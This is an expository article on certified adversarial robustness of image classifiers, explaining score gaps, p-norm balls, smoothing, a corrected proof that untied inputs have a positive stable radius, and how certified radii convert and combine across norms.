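# Why a classifier's predicted label is stable near an input, and how the guarantee depends on the norm

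## Classifiers, smoothing, norms and the attacker

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and a change to the photograph that no person would notice can change the label they return. Researchers in certified robustness look for guarantees against this. They try to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every input within some distance of a given photograph.

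The size of that distance depends on the classifier, the photograph and how distance is measured. It is easier to determine whether such a distance exists at all. Kao, Ko and Lu (2020), in *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation*, concluded that it does for a broad family of classifiers and a range of distance measures, and they described their guarantee as norm-independent. Their statement depends on a few definitions.

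### Scores, labels and ties

Most classifiers first compute a number for each class, called its score, and then predict the class with the highest score. Mathematicians call this class the "argmax" of the scores.

For example, a toy classifier labels two-pixel pictures as cat, dog or fox. Each pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1. The cat score is the brightness of the first pixel, the dog score is the brightness of the second, and the fox score is always 0.5. The picture (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.8 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.5 for fox, so the predicted label is cat. Fox is the runner-up class, and the score gap, meaning the top score minus the runner-up's, is 0.3.

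Darkening the first pixel until the picture is (0.5, 0.3) makes cat and fox tie at 0.5, so the argmax is no longer a single class. The inputs where two or more classes share the top score form the decision boundary. For the toy classifier it has three straight pieces: one between cat and fox, one between dog and fox, and a diagonal one between cat and dog where the two pixels are equally bright. The pieces meet at (0.5, 0.5), where all three classes tie. On the boundary, the label depends on the convention for ties, and some papers adopt none. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), for example, leaves the prediction undefined there.

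A tie between classes affects the label's stability only when it is for the highest score. At (0.9, 0.5), dog and fox tie at 0.5, but cat leads with 0.9 and stays ahead after small changes to the picture.

### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each coordinate of the input, which someone adds to the input. Calling it small requires a single number for its size. The usual choice is a p-norm. For a perturbation $\delta$ with $d$ coordinates and a number $p \geq 1$,

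$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(|\delta_1|^p + |\delta_2|^p + \dots + |\delta_d|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

As p grows, the largest coordinate dominates the sum, and for p = infinity the norm is just the largest absolute coordinate.

The perturbation (−0.3, 0.4) darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. Its 1-norm is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Its 2-norm, the straight-line length, is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Its infinity-norm is 0.4.

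The ball of radius r around an input contains all the inputs that a perturbation of norm less than r can reach. For an input with two pixels, one on each axis, the ball for p = 2 is a disc. For p = 1 it is a diamond whose corners lie at distance r to the left, to the right, above and below the input. For p = infinity it is a square with sides of length 2r parallel to the axes. With the same r, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, and all three touch at the four corners of the diamond.

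For a photograph, these shapes correspond to different kinds of tampering. Under the infinity-norm, every pixel can change at once, as long as none changes by more than r. The 1-norm limits the total change, however the attacker spreads it. The 2-norm is between the two. Cohen and colleagues note that when brightness is rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, a 2-norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 on the original scale, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8.

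None of these norms measures what a person would notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large perturbation in all of them, even though the photograph looks the same. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) therefore treats the norm ball as a threat model, an explicit and reproducible statement of what the attacker may do, and warns against reading it as a full account of visual similarity. The choice of norm also affects how robust a classifier looks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that withstands faint changes across the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels.

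### The attacker

The attacker targets a trained classifier. Given an input, the attacker may add any perturbation whose norm is within a given limit, and succeeds if the predicted label changes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this an evasion attack, as opposed to a poisoning attack, which tampers with the training. An altered input that changes the label is called an adversarial example.

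An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the label to any other, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular label, for instance to pass as a specific person in a face recognition system. Adding (−0.3, 0.4) to the toy picture (0.8, 0.3) gives (0.5, 0.7), which the classifier labels dog, so this perturbation works for an untargeted attacker and for a targeted attacker who wants dog. The untargeted attacker can also use a smaller perturbation, since darkening the first pixel by slightly more than 0.3 changes the label to fox. A targeted attacker who wants dog needs a perturbation with a 2-norm of at least about 0.35, because the nearest tie between cat and dog is at (0.55, 0.55).

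A targeted attack can never be easier than an untargeted one, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. A guarantee that the label stays the same therefore covers every target. Scionis and colleagues note that an attack program may combine the two, using a target class only to guide its search and counting any misclassification as a success.

NIST also classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs. This knowledge strongly affects how fast an attacker finds an adversarial example, but it doesn't affect a guarantee over a whole ball, because such a guarantee means that no perturbation in the ball changes the label.

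### The true radius and the certified radius

An input's true radius in a given norm is its distance to the nearest point where the label changes or the top score ties. Zhao calls essentially the same quantity the "local robust radius". The toy picture (0.8, 0.3) has a true radius of 0.3 in the 2-norm, because the nearest point on the decision boundary is (0.5, 0.3), where fox ties for the top score.

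We can read the true radius off a drawing of the toy classifier. A large neural network has no such drawing, so researchers bound the radius from above and below.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true radius. The perturbation (−0.3, 0.4) changes the label and has a 2-norm of 0.5, so the true radius in that norm is at most 0.5. A better attack, which darkens the first pixel by 0.31 and leaves the second unchanged, lowers the bound to 0.31. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Scionis and colleagues run a pool of them on each input and keep the shortest distance found, which gives a tighter upper bound.

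A lower bound on the true radius requires a proof, which is short in the toy case. A perturbation with a 2-norm of r changes each pixel by at most r, so each score changes by at most r, and the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2r. The gap at (0.8, 0.3) is 0.3, so no perturbation with a 2-norm below 0.15 can close it. This makes 0.15 a certified radius, meaning a proved lower bound on the true radius. It is only half the true radius because the proof allows for a rise in the fox score, which is constant. Certificates for real networks also tend to underestimate the true radius, because they have to allow for combinations of changes that no actual input produces.

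Together, the better attack and the proof place the true radius between 0.15 and 0.31.

A failed attack does not establish a bound on robustness, because the search may have missed an adversarial example within the budget. Zhao insists that such a failure is not evidence of robustness. NIST describes a series of published defences that withstood weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, including 13 that a single group of researchers circumvented in one study.

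A failed certification is just as inconclusive. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which determine whether a label-changing perturbation exists within a given radius, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or give no answer. A conservative method may give no answer even when no such perturbation exists. As of 2019, nobody had shown that exact methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its scores), so most certified radii come from conservative methods.

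Kao and colleagues use "certified radius" to mean the true radius, which is the smallest distance at which the label changes. The term more commonly means a proven lower bound on that distance, and this usage is safer.

### A stable label can be wrong

Nothing so far depends on the label being correct. Suppose the toy picture (0.8, 0.3) really shows a fox. The classifier labels it cat and keeps that wrong label under every perturbation with a 2-norm below 0.3. In the extreme case, a classifier that returns "cat" for every input has an infinite true radius everywhere.

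Papers differ in how they treat correctness. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines local robustness purely as an unchanged argmax and uses correctness only when grading a model, by the share of test inputs whose label is both correct and provably stable. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) defines the radius as the distance to the nearest input whose predicted label differs from the true one, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong has radius zero. The mislabelled fox therefore has a radius of 0.3 under the first definition and zero under the second. The proposition of Kao and colleagues concerns only stability.

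The two properties also differ in measured results. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, one classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained was correct on 67% of test images, and both correct and certified at a 2-norm radius of 0.5 on 49%. On the remaining 18%, the label was correct but not certified at that radius, though some of those labels may still be stable.

### Smoothing, and the claim of 2020

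The proposition concerns smoothed classifiers. A smoothed classifier scores an input by taking a weighted average of the outputs of an existing model, the base classifier, at many points. If the base classifier returns only labels, and it assigns the label cat to points carrying 70% of the weight and fox to the rest, the smoothed scores are 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for fox. The weights change gradually as the input moves, so the smoothed scores do too, even where the base classifier jumps from one label to another.

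There are many ways to choose the weights. Gaussian smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed, adds normally distributed noise to the input and scores each class by the probability that the base classifier returns that class. Bernstein smoothing, which Kao and colleagues introduced for this purpose, takes the base classifier's scores on a regular grid of points and weights them by binomial probabilities, which are the probabilities of getting each possible number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

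The 2020 proposition applies to smoothed classifiers whose inputs are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. For any input at which no two classes have equal scores, there is a positive number R such that every perturbation with a p-norm below R leaves the predicted label unchanged. This holds for any p above 1.

The proposition guarantees a positive R but doesn't give its value, and the largest R that works can vary with the input and the norm. Its condition on ties is also stricter than the definition of the decision boundary suggests. At the toy picture (0.9, 0.5), cat leads comfortably and only the two losing classes tie, but that tie still excludes the input from the proposition as Kao and colleagues word it.

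## Why a positive radius exists at every input without a tie

Kao and colleagues state their result for smoothed classifiers in Proposition 1, in the body of the paper, and for any classifier with continuous scores in Lemma 1, in the appendix. Scores are continuous at an input x if the scores at z get as close as desired to those at x once z is close enough to x. Smoothed scores are continuous, so the proposition follows from the lemma.

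In the lemma, a continuous function $f$ takes an input with $d$ coordinates between 0 and 1 and returns $K$ scores, one per class. $A$ is the set of score lists in which no two scores are equal, and $X$ is the set of inputs whose scores belong to $A$:

$$A = \{y \in \mathbb{R}^K : y_i \neq y_j \text{ for all } i \neq j\}, \qquad X = \{x \in [0,1]^d : f(x) \in A\}.$$

For every x in X there is then an R > 0 such that, for p > 1,

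$$\|\delta\|_p < R \;\Longrightarrow\; \arg\max_i f_i(x+\delta) = \arg\max_i f_i(x).$$

Proposition 1 is the same statement with a smoothed function in place of f. Kao and colleagues don't mention that when x is near the edge of the cube $[0,1]^d$, the point x + δ can fall outside it. f has no scores there, so only perturbations that keep every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1 should count.

### Gaps in the printed proof

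Kao and colleagues argue by contradiction. They suppose that for some perturbation δ smaller than R, the top score at x' = x + δ is tied or belongs to another class.

They correctly note that if the top score ties, then f(x') is outside A and so x' is outside X, and they end the case there. But this contradicts nothing, because no earlier step shows that the whole ball around x lies inside X.

If another class wins at x', Kao and colleagues let r be the distance between the lists of scores f(x) and f(x'). They take the open ball of radius r around f(x) and consider its preimage, the set of all inputs whose scores land in that ball. Continuity makes this set open, so each of its points has a small ball around it that lies within the set. But they treat the preimage itself as a ball around x that lies inside X, and it need not be a ball or lie inside X.

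For example, take a classifier for single pixels whose cat score is (2x − 1)², where x is the brightness, and whose fox score is always 0.5. At x = 0.1 the cat score is 0.64, so the label is cat. At x' = 0.5 the cat score is 0 and the label is fox, which makes r = 0.64. The preimage of the ball is then two separate intervals, which contain every brightness from 0 to 1 except 0.5. They include a brightness of about 0.146, where cat and fox tie. The scores are continuous everywhere, although Kao and colleagues treat a tied point of this kind as proof that f is discontinuous.

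The underlying error is that their argument starts from an arbitrary R instead of choosing one. If it worked, it would also work for R = 10, and no classifier with continuous scores could ever change its label. But the toy classifier for two-pixel pictures has continuous scores, and it labels (0.8, 0.3) cat and (0.5, 0.7) dog.

### A complete proof

The lemma is true all the same, and the repair is short. Let c be the predicted class at x. For any input z, let g(z) be the smallest lead that c has over another class:

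$$g(z) = \min_{j \neq c}\,\bigl(f_c(z) - f_j(z)\bigr).$$

Class c is the sole winner at z exactly when g(z) is positive.

Each of the K − 1 differences inside the minimum is continuous. The minimum of finitely many continuous functions is also continuous, because if every difference changes by less than some amount, so does the smallest. There is no tie at x, so g(x) equals some positive number m. Because g is continuous, there is an R > 0 such that g changes by less than m at every input within distance R of x. At all those inputs, g is still positive, so the predicted label is still c.

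Suppose the scores at x are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so m = 0.20. As long as every score changes by less than 0.1, the top score stays above 0.40 and the other two stay below it, so the label cannot change. Because the scores are continuous, each has a positive distance from x within which it changes by less than 0.1. R can be the smallest of these three distances.

*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) proves the part of this argument that concerns only the scores. It shows that the label stays the same as long as the absolute changes in the scores add up to less than the lead, which is 0.20 in the example. The leader's fall and the challenger's rise both count towards this sum. Because the scores depend continuously on the input, any small enough change to the input keeps the sum below the lead and leaves the label unchanged.

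The number of classes has to be finite, because infinitely many positive distances can get arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the input is a single pixel of brightness x, and cat always scores 0.5. There are infinitely many other classes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and class j scores jx, up to a maximum of 1. On a black pixel, every other class scores 0, so cat leads by 0.5. But at any brightness above zero, a class with a high enough number outscores cat.

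### Only the top score has to be untied

The proof uses the tie condition only to show that g(x) > 0, which holds whenever no class ties with the winner. Kao and colleagues use a stricter condition, that all the scores differ, which can exclude every input. For example, suppose a smoothed classifier averages the labels that a base classifier returns, and there are two classes that the base classifier never returns. Both classes then score exactly zero at every input, so they always tie, X is empty, and the lemma as worded applies to no input. Under the weaker condition, the lemma applies to every input that has a sole winner.

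At a tie for the top score, the radius can be zero. Cat and fox tie at the toy picture (0.5, 0.3), and the slightest brightening of the first pixel makes the label cat, while the slightest darkening makes it fox. The scores barely change. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) met the same problem in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, when they asked whether removing one training example changes a prediction. They point out that stable scores don't imply a stable label, because the argmax is discontinuous.

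Their remedy, the "inflated argmax", returns a set of labels when the top scores are close. It includes a class if a change to the scores with a 2-norm below some ε would put that class ahead by at least ε/√2. With ε = 0.1, scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 give one label, while scores of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20 give the two leading ones. Any two lists of scores less than ε apart share at least one label under this rule, so a change that small can't replace the single label "cat" with the single label "fox". The drawback is an ambiguous answer near the boundary.

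### Continuity is enough

The proof does not use smoothness, in the sense of having derivatives of every order. Kao and colleagues note this before Lemma 1 and conclude that their method also applies directly to neural networks. An ordinary network chains together operations such as weighted sums and the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, but it is continuous, and a chain of continuous operations is continuous. An ordinary network therefore has a positive radius at every untied input, even without smoothing. Smoothing can still help with the size of the radius by limiting how fast the scores change.

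If the scores jump, an input without a tie can have no positive radius. Suppose a classifier of single-pixel images gives cat a score of 0.9 for brightness up to and including 0.5 and 0.1 above that, while dog always scores 0.5. At a brightness of exactly 0.5, cat leads by 0.4, yet any increase in brightness changes the label to dog.

The jump rules out a positive radius only at the input where it occurs. At a brightness of 0.4, the same classifier has a radius of 0.1, because its scores are constant until the jump. The proof needs the scores to be continuous only at x.

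### The exponent p

Kao and colleagues give no reason for requiring p > 1, and the proof works without it. The infinity-norm of δ is its largest absolute coordinate. For every p above zero, this is at most ‖δ‖ₚ, because the pth power of that coordinate is one of the terms in the sum that defines ‖δ‖ₚ. Any R that works for the infinity-norm therefore works for every other p as well, including p = 1. The lemma's wording doesn't specify whether R may depend on p or must be the same for every p, but a single R works for all of them, so the lemma is true on both readings.

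The same holds for norms outside the p-norm family. On a space with finitely many coordinates, every ball in one norm contains a smaller ball, with the same centre, in any other norm. The inner ball's radius depends on the conversion factors between the norms, but any positive radius is enough to prove existence.

The proof also works for powers p between 0 and 1, although the formula no longer defines a norm. A norm must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. With p = 1/2, the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum (1, 1) has size (1 + 1)² = 4. The balls for these p have sides that curve inwards, but they still shrink to x as their radius goes to 0, which is the only property of the balls that the proof uses.

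For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the ball is strictly convex, meaning that its surface contains no straight segments. A ball that grows around x therefore first touches a hyperplane (the counterpart of a straight line in higher dimensions) at exactly one point. The square ball of the infinity-norm has flat sides. When it grows around the toy picture (0.8, 0.1), it reaches the boundary between cat and fox at a radius of 0.3 and touches every point from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.4) at once. In the 2-norm, the only nearest point is (0.5, 0.1). Having a single nearest point may help a program that searches for the nearest boundary point, as the method of Kao and colleagues does. It does not affect whether a positive radius exists, and in this example the radius is 0.3 in both norms.

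At p = 0 the claim is trivial. By convention, the size of a perturbation for p = 0 is the number of coordinates it changes, however large the changes are. R = 1 then works for every classifier, continuous or not, because the only perturbation that changes fewer than one coordinate is the zero perturbation. Any larger R can fail, since darkening the first pixel of (0.8, 0.3) to 0.4 changes only one coordinate and switches the label from cat to fox.

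When inputs have infinitely many coordinates, the radius can be positive in one norm and zero in another, because different norms can have different neighbourhoods. Suppose only finitely many coordinates of each input are nonzero, the cat score is always 0.5, and the dog score is the sum of the coordinates. At the all-zero input, cat leads by 0.5. An attacker who adds 1/n to each of n coordinates raises the dog score to 1, which changes the label to dog. The infinity-norm of this perturbation is only 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The radius is therefore zero in the infinity-norm, although it is 0.5 in the 1-norm.

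This example does not contradict the proof, because the dog score is continuous in the 1-norm but not in the infinity-norm. A real photograph has finitely many coordinates, so the lemma applies to it in both norms. With d coordinates, this classifier has an infinity-norm radius of 0.5/d, which is about 0.000003 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

### Scores that a computer rounds

This argument assumes exact scores. A computer rounds each intermediate result, so a computed sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can differ from one run to the next. The computed score of a fixed input can then vary between runs, so it is not a function of the input alone,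 and the continuity assumption fails.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, using a linear classifier with 1,000 coordinates. They started with inputs exactly on the decision boundary, where the sum that decides the label should be zero. Over 1,000 identical runs on a GPU, the sum varied by up to about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction. When they simulated different orders of addition, it varied by about 3 × 10⁻⁹. They then moved away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹². After 700 steps the repeated runs no longer disagreed, and after 2,400 steps none of the simulated orders changed the label.

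The lemma can be amended to account for rounding. Suppose rounding shifts each score by at most η. Wherever the score gap exceeds 2η, the computed label matches the exact one. Because the gap is continuous, any input whose gap exceeds 2η has a ball around it in which the computed label can't change. An input with a positive gap of at most 2η has a positive radius in exact arithmetic but may have none when the scores are rounded.

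An attacker can exploit this without changing the input. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran large matrix multiplications on the same GPU as the classifier and searched for the matrix size that best disturbed the order of the classifier's additions. This made the linear classifier output the label they wanted at least 82.7% of the time for inputs close enough to the boundary.

They also tried it on a ten-layer graph neural network, a type of network for data made of linked items. On unaltered inputs, the average number of correct labels out of 500 fell from 405 to 403, a drop smaller than the standard deviation of about nine across separately trained copies of the network. The drop was larger when a conventional attack had already moved the inputs towards the boundary, from 316 to 303 in one setting. They estimate that robustness tests that ignore such effects can overstate the result by up to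 4.6%.

### No single radius serves all inputs

The radius in the lemma may depend on x, and for almost any classifier it has to. In the 2-norm, the toy pictures (0.8, 0.3), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.501, 0.3) have true radii of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.001. No single positive radius works for every input, because inputs close enough to the decision boundary have smaller true radii. The only exception is a classifier with no decision boundary, which gives every input in the cube the same label if its scores are continuous.

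A single positive radius works for every input in a finite test set, because the smallest of finitely many positive radii is positive. But that radius depends on which inputs are in the set. The average radius has the same weakness, and *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that drawing more test examples from near the boundary lowers the average even if the classifier is unchanged.

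Researchers usually fix one radius for all inputs before they train the model. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) describes the dilemma this creates. If two inputs of different classes are close together, the balls around them overlap at a large radius, and no classifier can label both balls correctly throughout. A smaller radius avoids the overlap but gives up protection that more isolated inputs could have had.

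Knowing that the scores are continuous and how large the gap is doesn't determine the size of the radius. Suppose a classifier's input is a single pixel, its cat score is always 0.5, and its dog score is the pixel's brightness multiplied by s. On a black pixel the gap is 0.5 for every s, but the radius is 0.5/s, which is 0.05 for s = 10 and 0.0005 for s = 1,000. To get a number for R, one also needs a limit on how steeply the scores can change, such as a Lipschitz constant.

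A positive radius can be too small to be useful, as undefended image classifiers show. In April 2026, the last entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, was an ordinary network with standard training. It correctly labelled 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, but its accuracy under attack was 0.0%. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attack programs, and could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, sets this infinity-norm limit for the test.

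The network's scores are continuous, so by the lemma every image without a tie for the top score has a positive radius. The attacks show that this radius is at most about 0.031 for almost every correctly labelled image. The lemma applies equally to the top entry on the leaderboard, which kept 73.71% accuracy under the same attacks.

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool, an attack that searches for small label-changing perturbations, to estimate the distance from images to the boundary throughout training. The average distance jumped after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while the network's accuracy was still improving. Training on adversarial examples largely prevented the decline. They also note that random noise seldom changes the label, and infer that the boundary is close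 in a few directions and further away in most others. The true radius is the distance to the boundary in the closest direction.

An adversarial example normally has no tie either, so its wrong label also has a positive radius. Bell and colleagues compared the stability of correct and adversarial labels by adding random Gaussian noise to an image and finding the largest standard deviation up to which at least 70% of the noisy copies kept the label. For VGG16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, this averaged 0.0146 for photographs of goldfinches and 0.0011 for adversarial versions of them. For a single-layer classifier of handwritten digits, one of the simplest networks they tried, it was 0.93 for the original digits and 1.68 for the adversarial ones. Fooling that network took such a large change that the altered digit was often more stable than a natural one.

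## How the size of the radius changes with the norm

The toy picture (0.8, 0.3) has a true radius of 0.3 in the 2-norm, the distance to the tie with fox, but only 0.25 in the infinity-norm. In the infinity-norm, an attacker who darkens the first pixel can brighten the second by the same amount without increasing the size of the change. Changing both by 0.25 gives (0.55, 0.55), where cat and dog tie.

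The radii in two different p-norms with p ≥ 1 can differ by a factor of up to the number of values in the input. That is a factor of two for an image with two greyscale pixels, and 150,528 for a typical ImageNet photograph, which has that many colour values.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

For a perturbation δ with d coordinates and 1 ≤ p ≤ q,

$$\|\delta\|_q \;\le\; \|\delta\|_p \;\le\; d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\|\delta\|_q,$$

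where 1/q counts as 0 if q is infinity.

To prove the left inequality, we rescale δ so that its p-norm is 1. No coordinate then exceeds 1 in absolute value, and raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power cannot increase it. The sum of the qth powers of the absolute values is therefore at most the sum of their pth powers, which is 1, so the q-norm is at most 1. For q = infinity, the q-norm is the largest absolute value, which is also at most 1.

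The right inequality follows from a standard fact about averages, that a mean based on higher powers is at least as large as one based on lower powers:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p} \le \left(\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i|\delta_i|^q\right)^{1/q}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $d^{1/p}$ gives the result.

Let $r_p$ be the true radius at an input in the p-norm. The perturbation that reaches the decision boundary most cheaply in the p-norm has a q-norm of at most $r_p$, so $r_q \le r_p$. The cheapest one in the q-norm has a p-norm of at most $d^{1/p-1/q}\,r_q$. Together,

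$$r_q \;\le\; r_p \;\le\; d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,r_q.$$

The 1-norm radius is therefore the largest and the infinity-norm radius the smallest. A radius certified in the infinity-norm also holds in every other p-norm. Converting a certificate from another p-norm to the infinity-norm shrinks the radius. For example, a 2-norm radius of $r_2$ guarantees an infinity-norm radius of only $r_2/\sqrt{d}$.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. A 2-norm radius of 0.5 guarantees an infinity-norm radius of 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so the same 2-norm radius guarantees only about 0.33/255, a third of one brightness level. Guaranteeing an infinity-norm radius of 8/255, which RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, would require a 2-norm radius of about 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet.

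These are worst-case conversions. A CIFAR-10 image with a 2-norm radius of 0.5 can have an infinity-norm radius anywhere between 2.3/255 and 0.5. The radius is 2.3/255 only if changing all 3,072 values by the same amount, up or down, can reach a boundary point that is nearest in the 2-norm. The toy picture (0.9, 0.7) is a two-dimensional example. Its nearest tie is at (0.8, 0.8), and its radii are 0.2 in the 1-norm, 0.14 in the 2-norm and 0.1 in the infinity-norm.

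At the other extreme, the radius is the same in every norm, as at (0.8, 0.1), where an attacker gains nothing by changing the second pixel. The 2-norm and infinity-norm radii can be equal only if the nearest boundary point in the 2-norm differs from the input in a single coordinate. Even then, the radii can differ because another class may be closer in the infinity-norm, as at (0.8, 0.3).

A radius certified in one norm may not cover an attack budget of the same size in another. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a detector of malicious network traffic in the 2-norm, but its attackers have an infinity-norm budget of 0.05. A 2-norm radius of 0.05 does not cover that budget, so the paper multiplies 0.05 by the square root of the number of coordinates the budget applies to and counts the samples certified at that larger radius. On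 one dataset, RT-IoT2022, 65% of samples were both classified correctly and certified at the larger radius.

Certifying a radius directly in the infinity-norm avoids converting one from another norm, but smoothing methods still get small radii in the infinity-norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) attributes this to theoretical limits.

### Combining a 1-norm and an infinity-norm certificate

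Two certificates at the same input can guarantee more than either does alone. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, worked out how much. Suppose the label is constant in a 1-norm ball of radius $\epsilon_1$ and in an infinity-norm ball of radius $\epsilon_\infty$, with $\epsilon_\infty < \epsilon_1 < d\,\epsilon_\infty$ so that neither ball contains the other. Their Proposition 3.1 gives the smallest p-norm of any perturbation outside both balls, for d ≥ 2:

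$$\left(\epsilon_\infty^{\,p} + (d-1)\Bigl(\tfrac{\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty}{d-1}\Bigr)^{p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

A perturbation leaves the infinity-norm ball only if it changes some coordinate by at least $\epsilon_\infty$, and it leaves the 1-norm ball only if the absolute values of its changes add up to at least $\epsilon_1$. The smallest perturbation that does both changes one coordinate by exactly $\epsilon_\infty$ and spreads the remaining $\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_\infty$ evenly over the other d − 1.

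For example, for a CIFAR-10 image with brightness on the 0–255 scale, $\epsilon_\infty = 1$ and $\epsilon_1 = 55$, converting each certificate separately gives 2-norm radii of 1 and 55/55.4, or about 0.99. The proposition gives a larger radius of √(1 + 54²/3071), or about 1.40. The perturbation that attains this radius changes one value by 1 and each of the other 3,071 by about 0.018.

Croce and Hein get a much larger radius for affine classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the coordinates plus constants. They use the convex hull of the two balls, which contains the balls and every straight segment between their points. In the plane, the hull of a square and a diamond that sticks out of it is an octagon. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the smallest p-norm of any perturbation outside the hull:

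$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\left(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}},$$

where α is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$. Here q is the dual exponent, the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and no longer a second norm chosen freely.

In the example, $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ is exactly 55, so α = 0 and the 2-norm radius is 55/√55 = √55, or about 7.42. This is 5.3 times the radius from the union. The dimension d does not appear in the formula. When p = 2 and the ratio is a whole number, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$.

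An affine classifier can attain this value. Suppose its label changes once the sum of 55 particular colour values rises by 55, and the other 3,017 values have no effect. An attacker can raise one of the 55 values by 55 or all 55 by 1, so the 1-norm radius is 55 and the infinity-norm radius is 1. The smallest change in the 2-norm that changes the label is to raise all 55 by 1, so the 2-norm radius is √55.

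The hull's advantage is greatest when $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ is close to √d, as it is here. Croce and Hein calculate that the maximum gain in the 2-norm grows roughly as the fourth root of d and is about 3.8 for an MNIST image, a picture of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels.

### Why the hull needs flat boundaries

For an affine classifier, the inputs where cat outscores dog are all the points on one side of a hyperplane. The inputs labelled cat satisfy one such condition for each rival class, so they form a convex set. If that set contains both balls, it contains every segment between them and therefore their convex hull.

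A classifier with curved boundaries need not have convex label regions. In the example, a perturbation that changes one value by slightly more than 1 and the others by slightly more than 0.018 lies outside both balls but well inside the hull. Such a classifier can have a small pocket labelled fox around that point and still satisfy both certificates. Its 2-norm radius would then be about 1.40, not 7.42.

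ReLU networks fall between these cases. At a given input, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. The inputs for which the same ReLUs output zero form a region with flat sides, called a linear region. The network computes one affine function inside this region, and the hull argument works there.

Croce and Hein therefore measure the distances from the input to two sets of hyperplanes, the sides of the linear region and the decision boundaries that the local affine function would have. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_\infty$ be the smallest of these distances in the 1-norm and the infinity-norm. None of these hyperplanes then enters the interior of the hull of the two balls with these radii. In their Theorem 4.1, they substitute $\rho_1$ and $\rho_\infty$ into the hull formula to get a certified radius for every p between 1 and infinity at any correctly classified input. That radius may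 be small simply because a side of the linear region is near, even if the label is the same on the other side.

### Training networks for several norms

To make these distances larger, Croce and Hein added a penalty called MMR-Universal to the training objective. It pushes the nearest hyperplanes away from each training image in both the 1-norm and the infinity-norm. They trained small networks, with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 units, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), German Traffic Sign and CIFAR-10.

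The main measure was certified error over the 1-norm, 2-norm and infinity-norm balls together, which counts an image as an error unless a verifier proves that its label is correct throughout all three. The table gives ordinary error on the full test set and all other results on the first 1,000 test images. The last column shows the best result among the ten other training methods in the comparison.

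| Dataset | Radii in the 1-, 2- and infinity-norm | Ordinary error | Certified error | Lowest certified error of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.0% | 20.8% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 18.6% | 52.9% | 86.8% |
| German Traffic Sign | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 16.0% | 52.4% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 47.0% | 64.6% | 98.0% |

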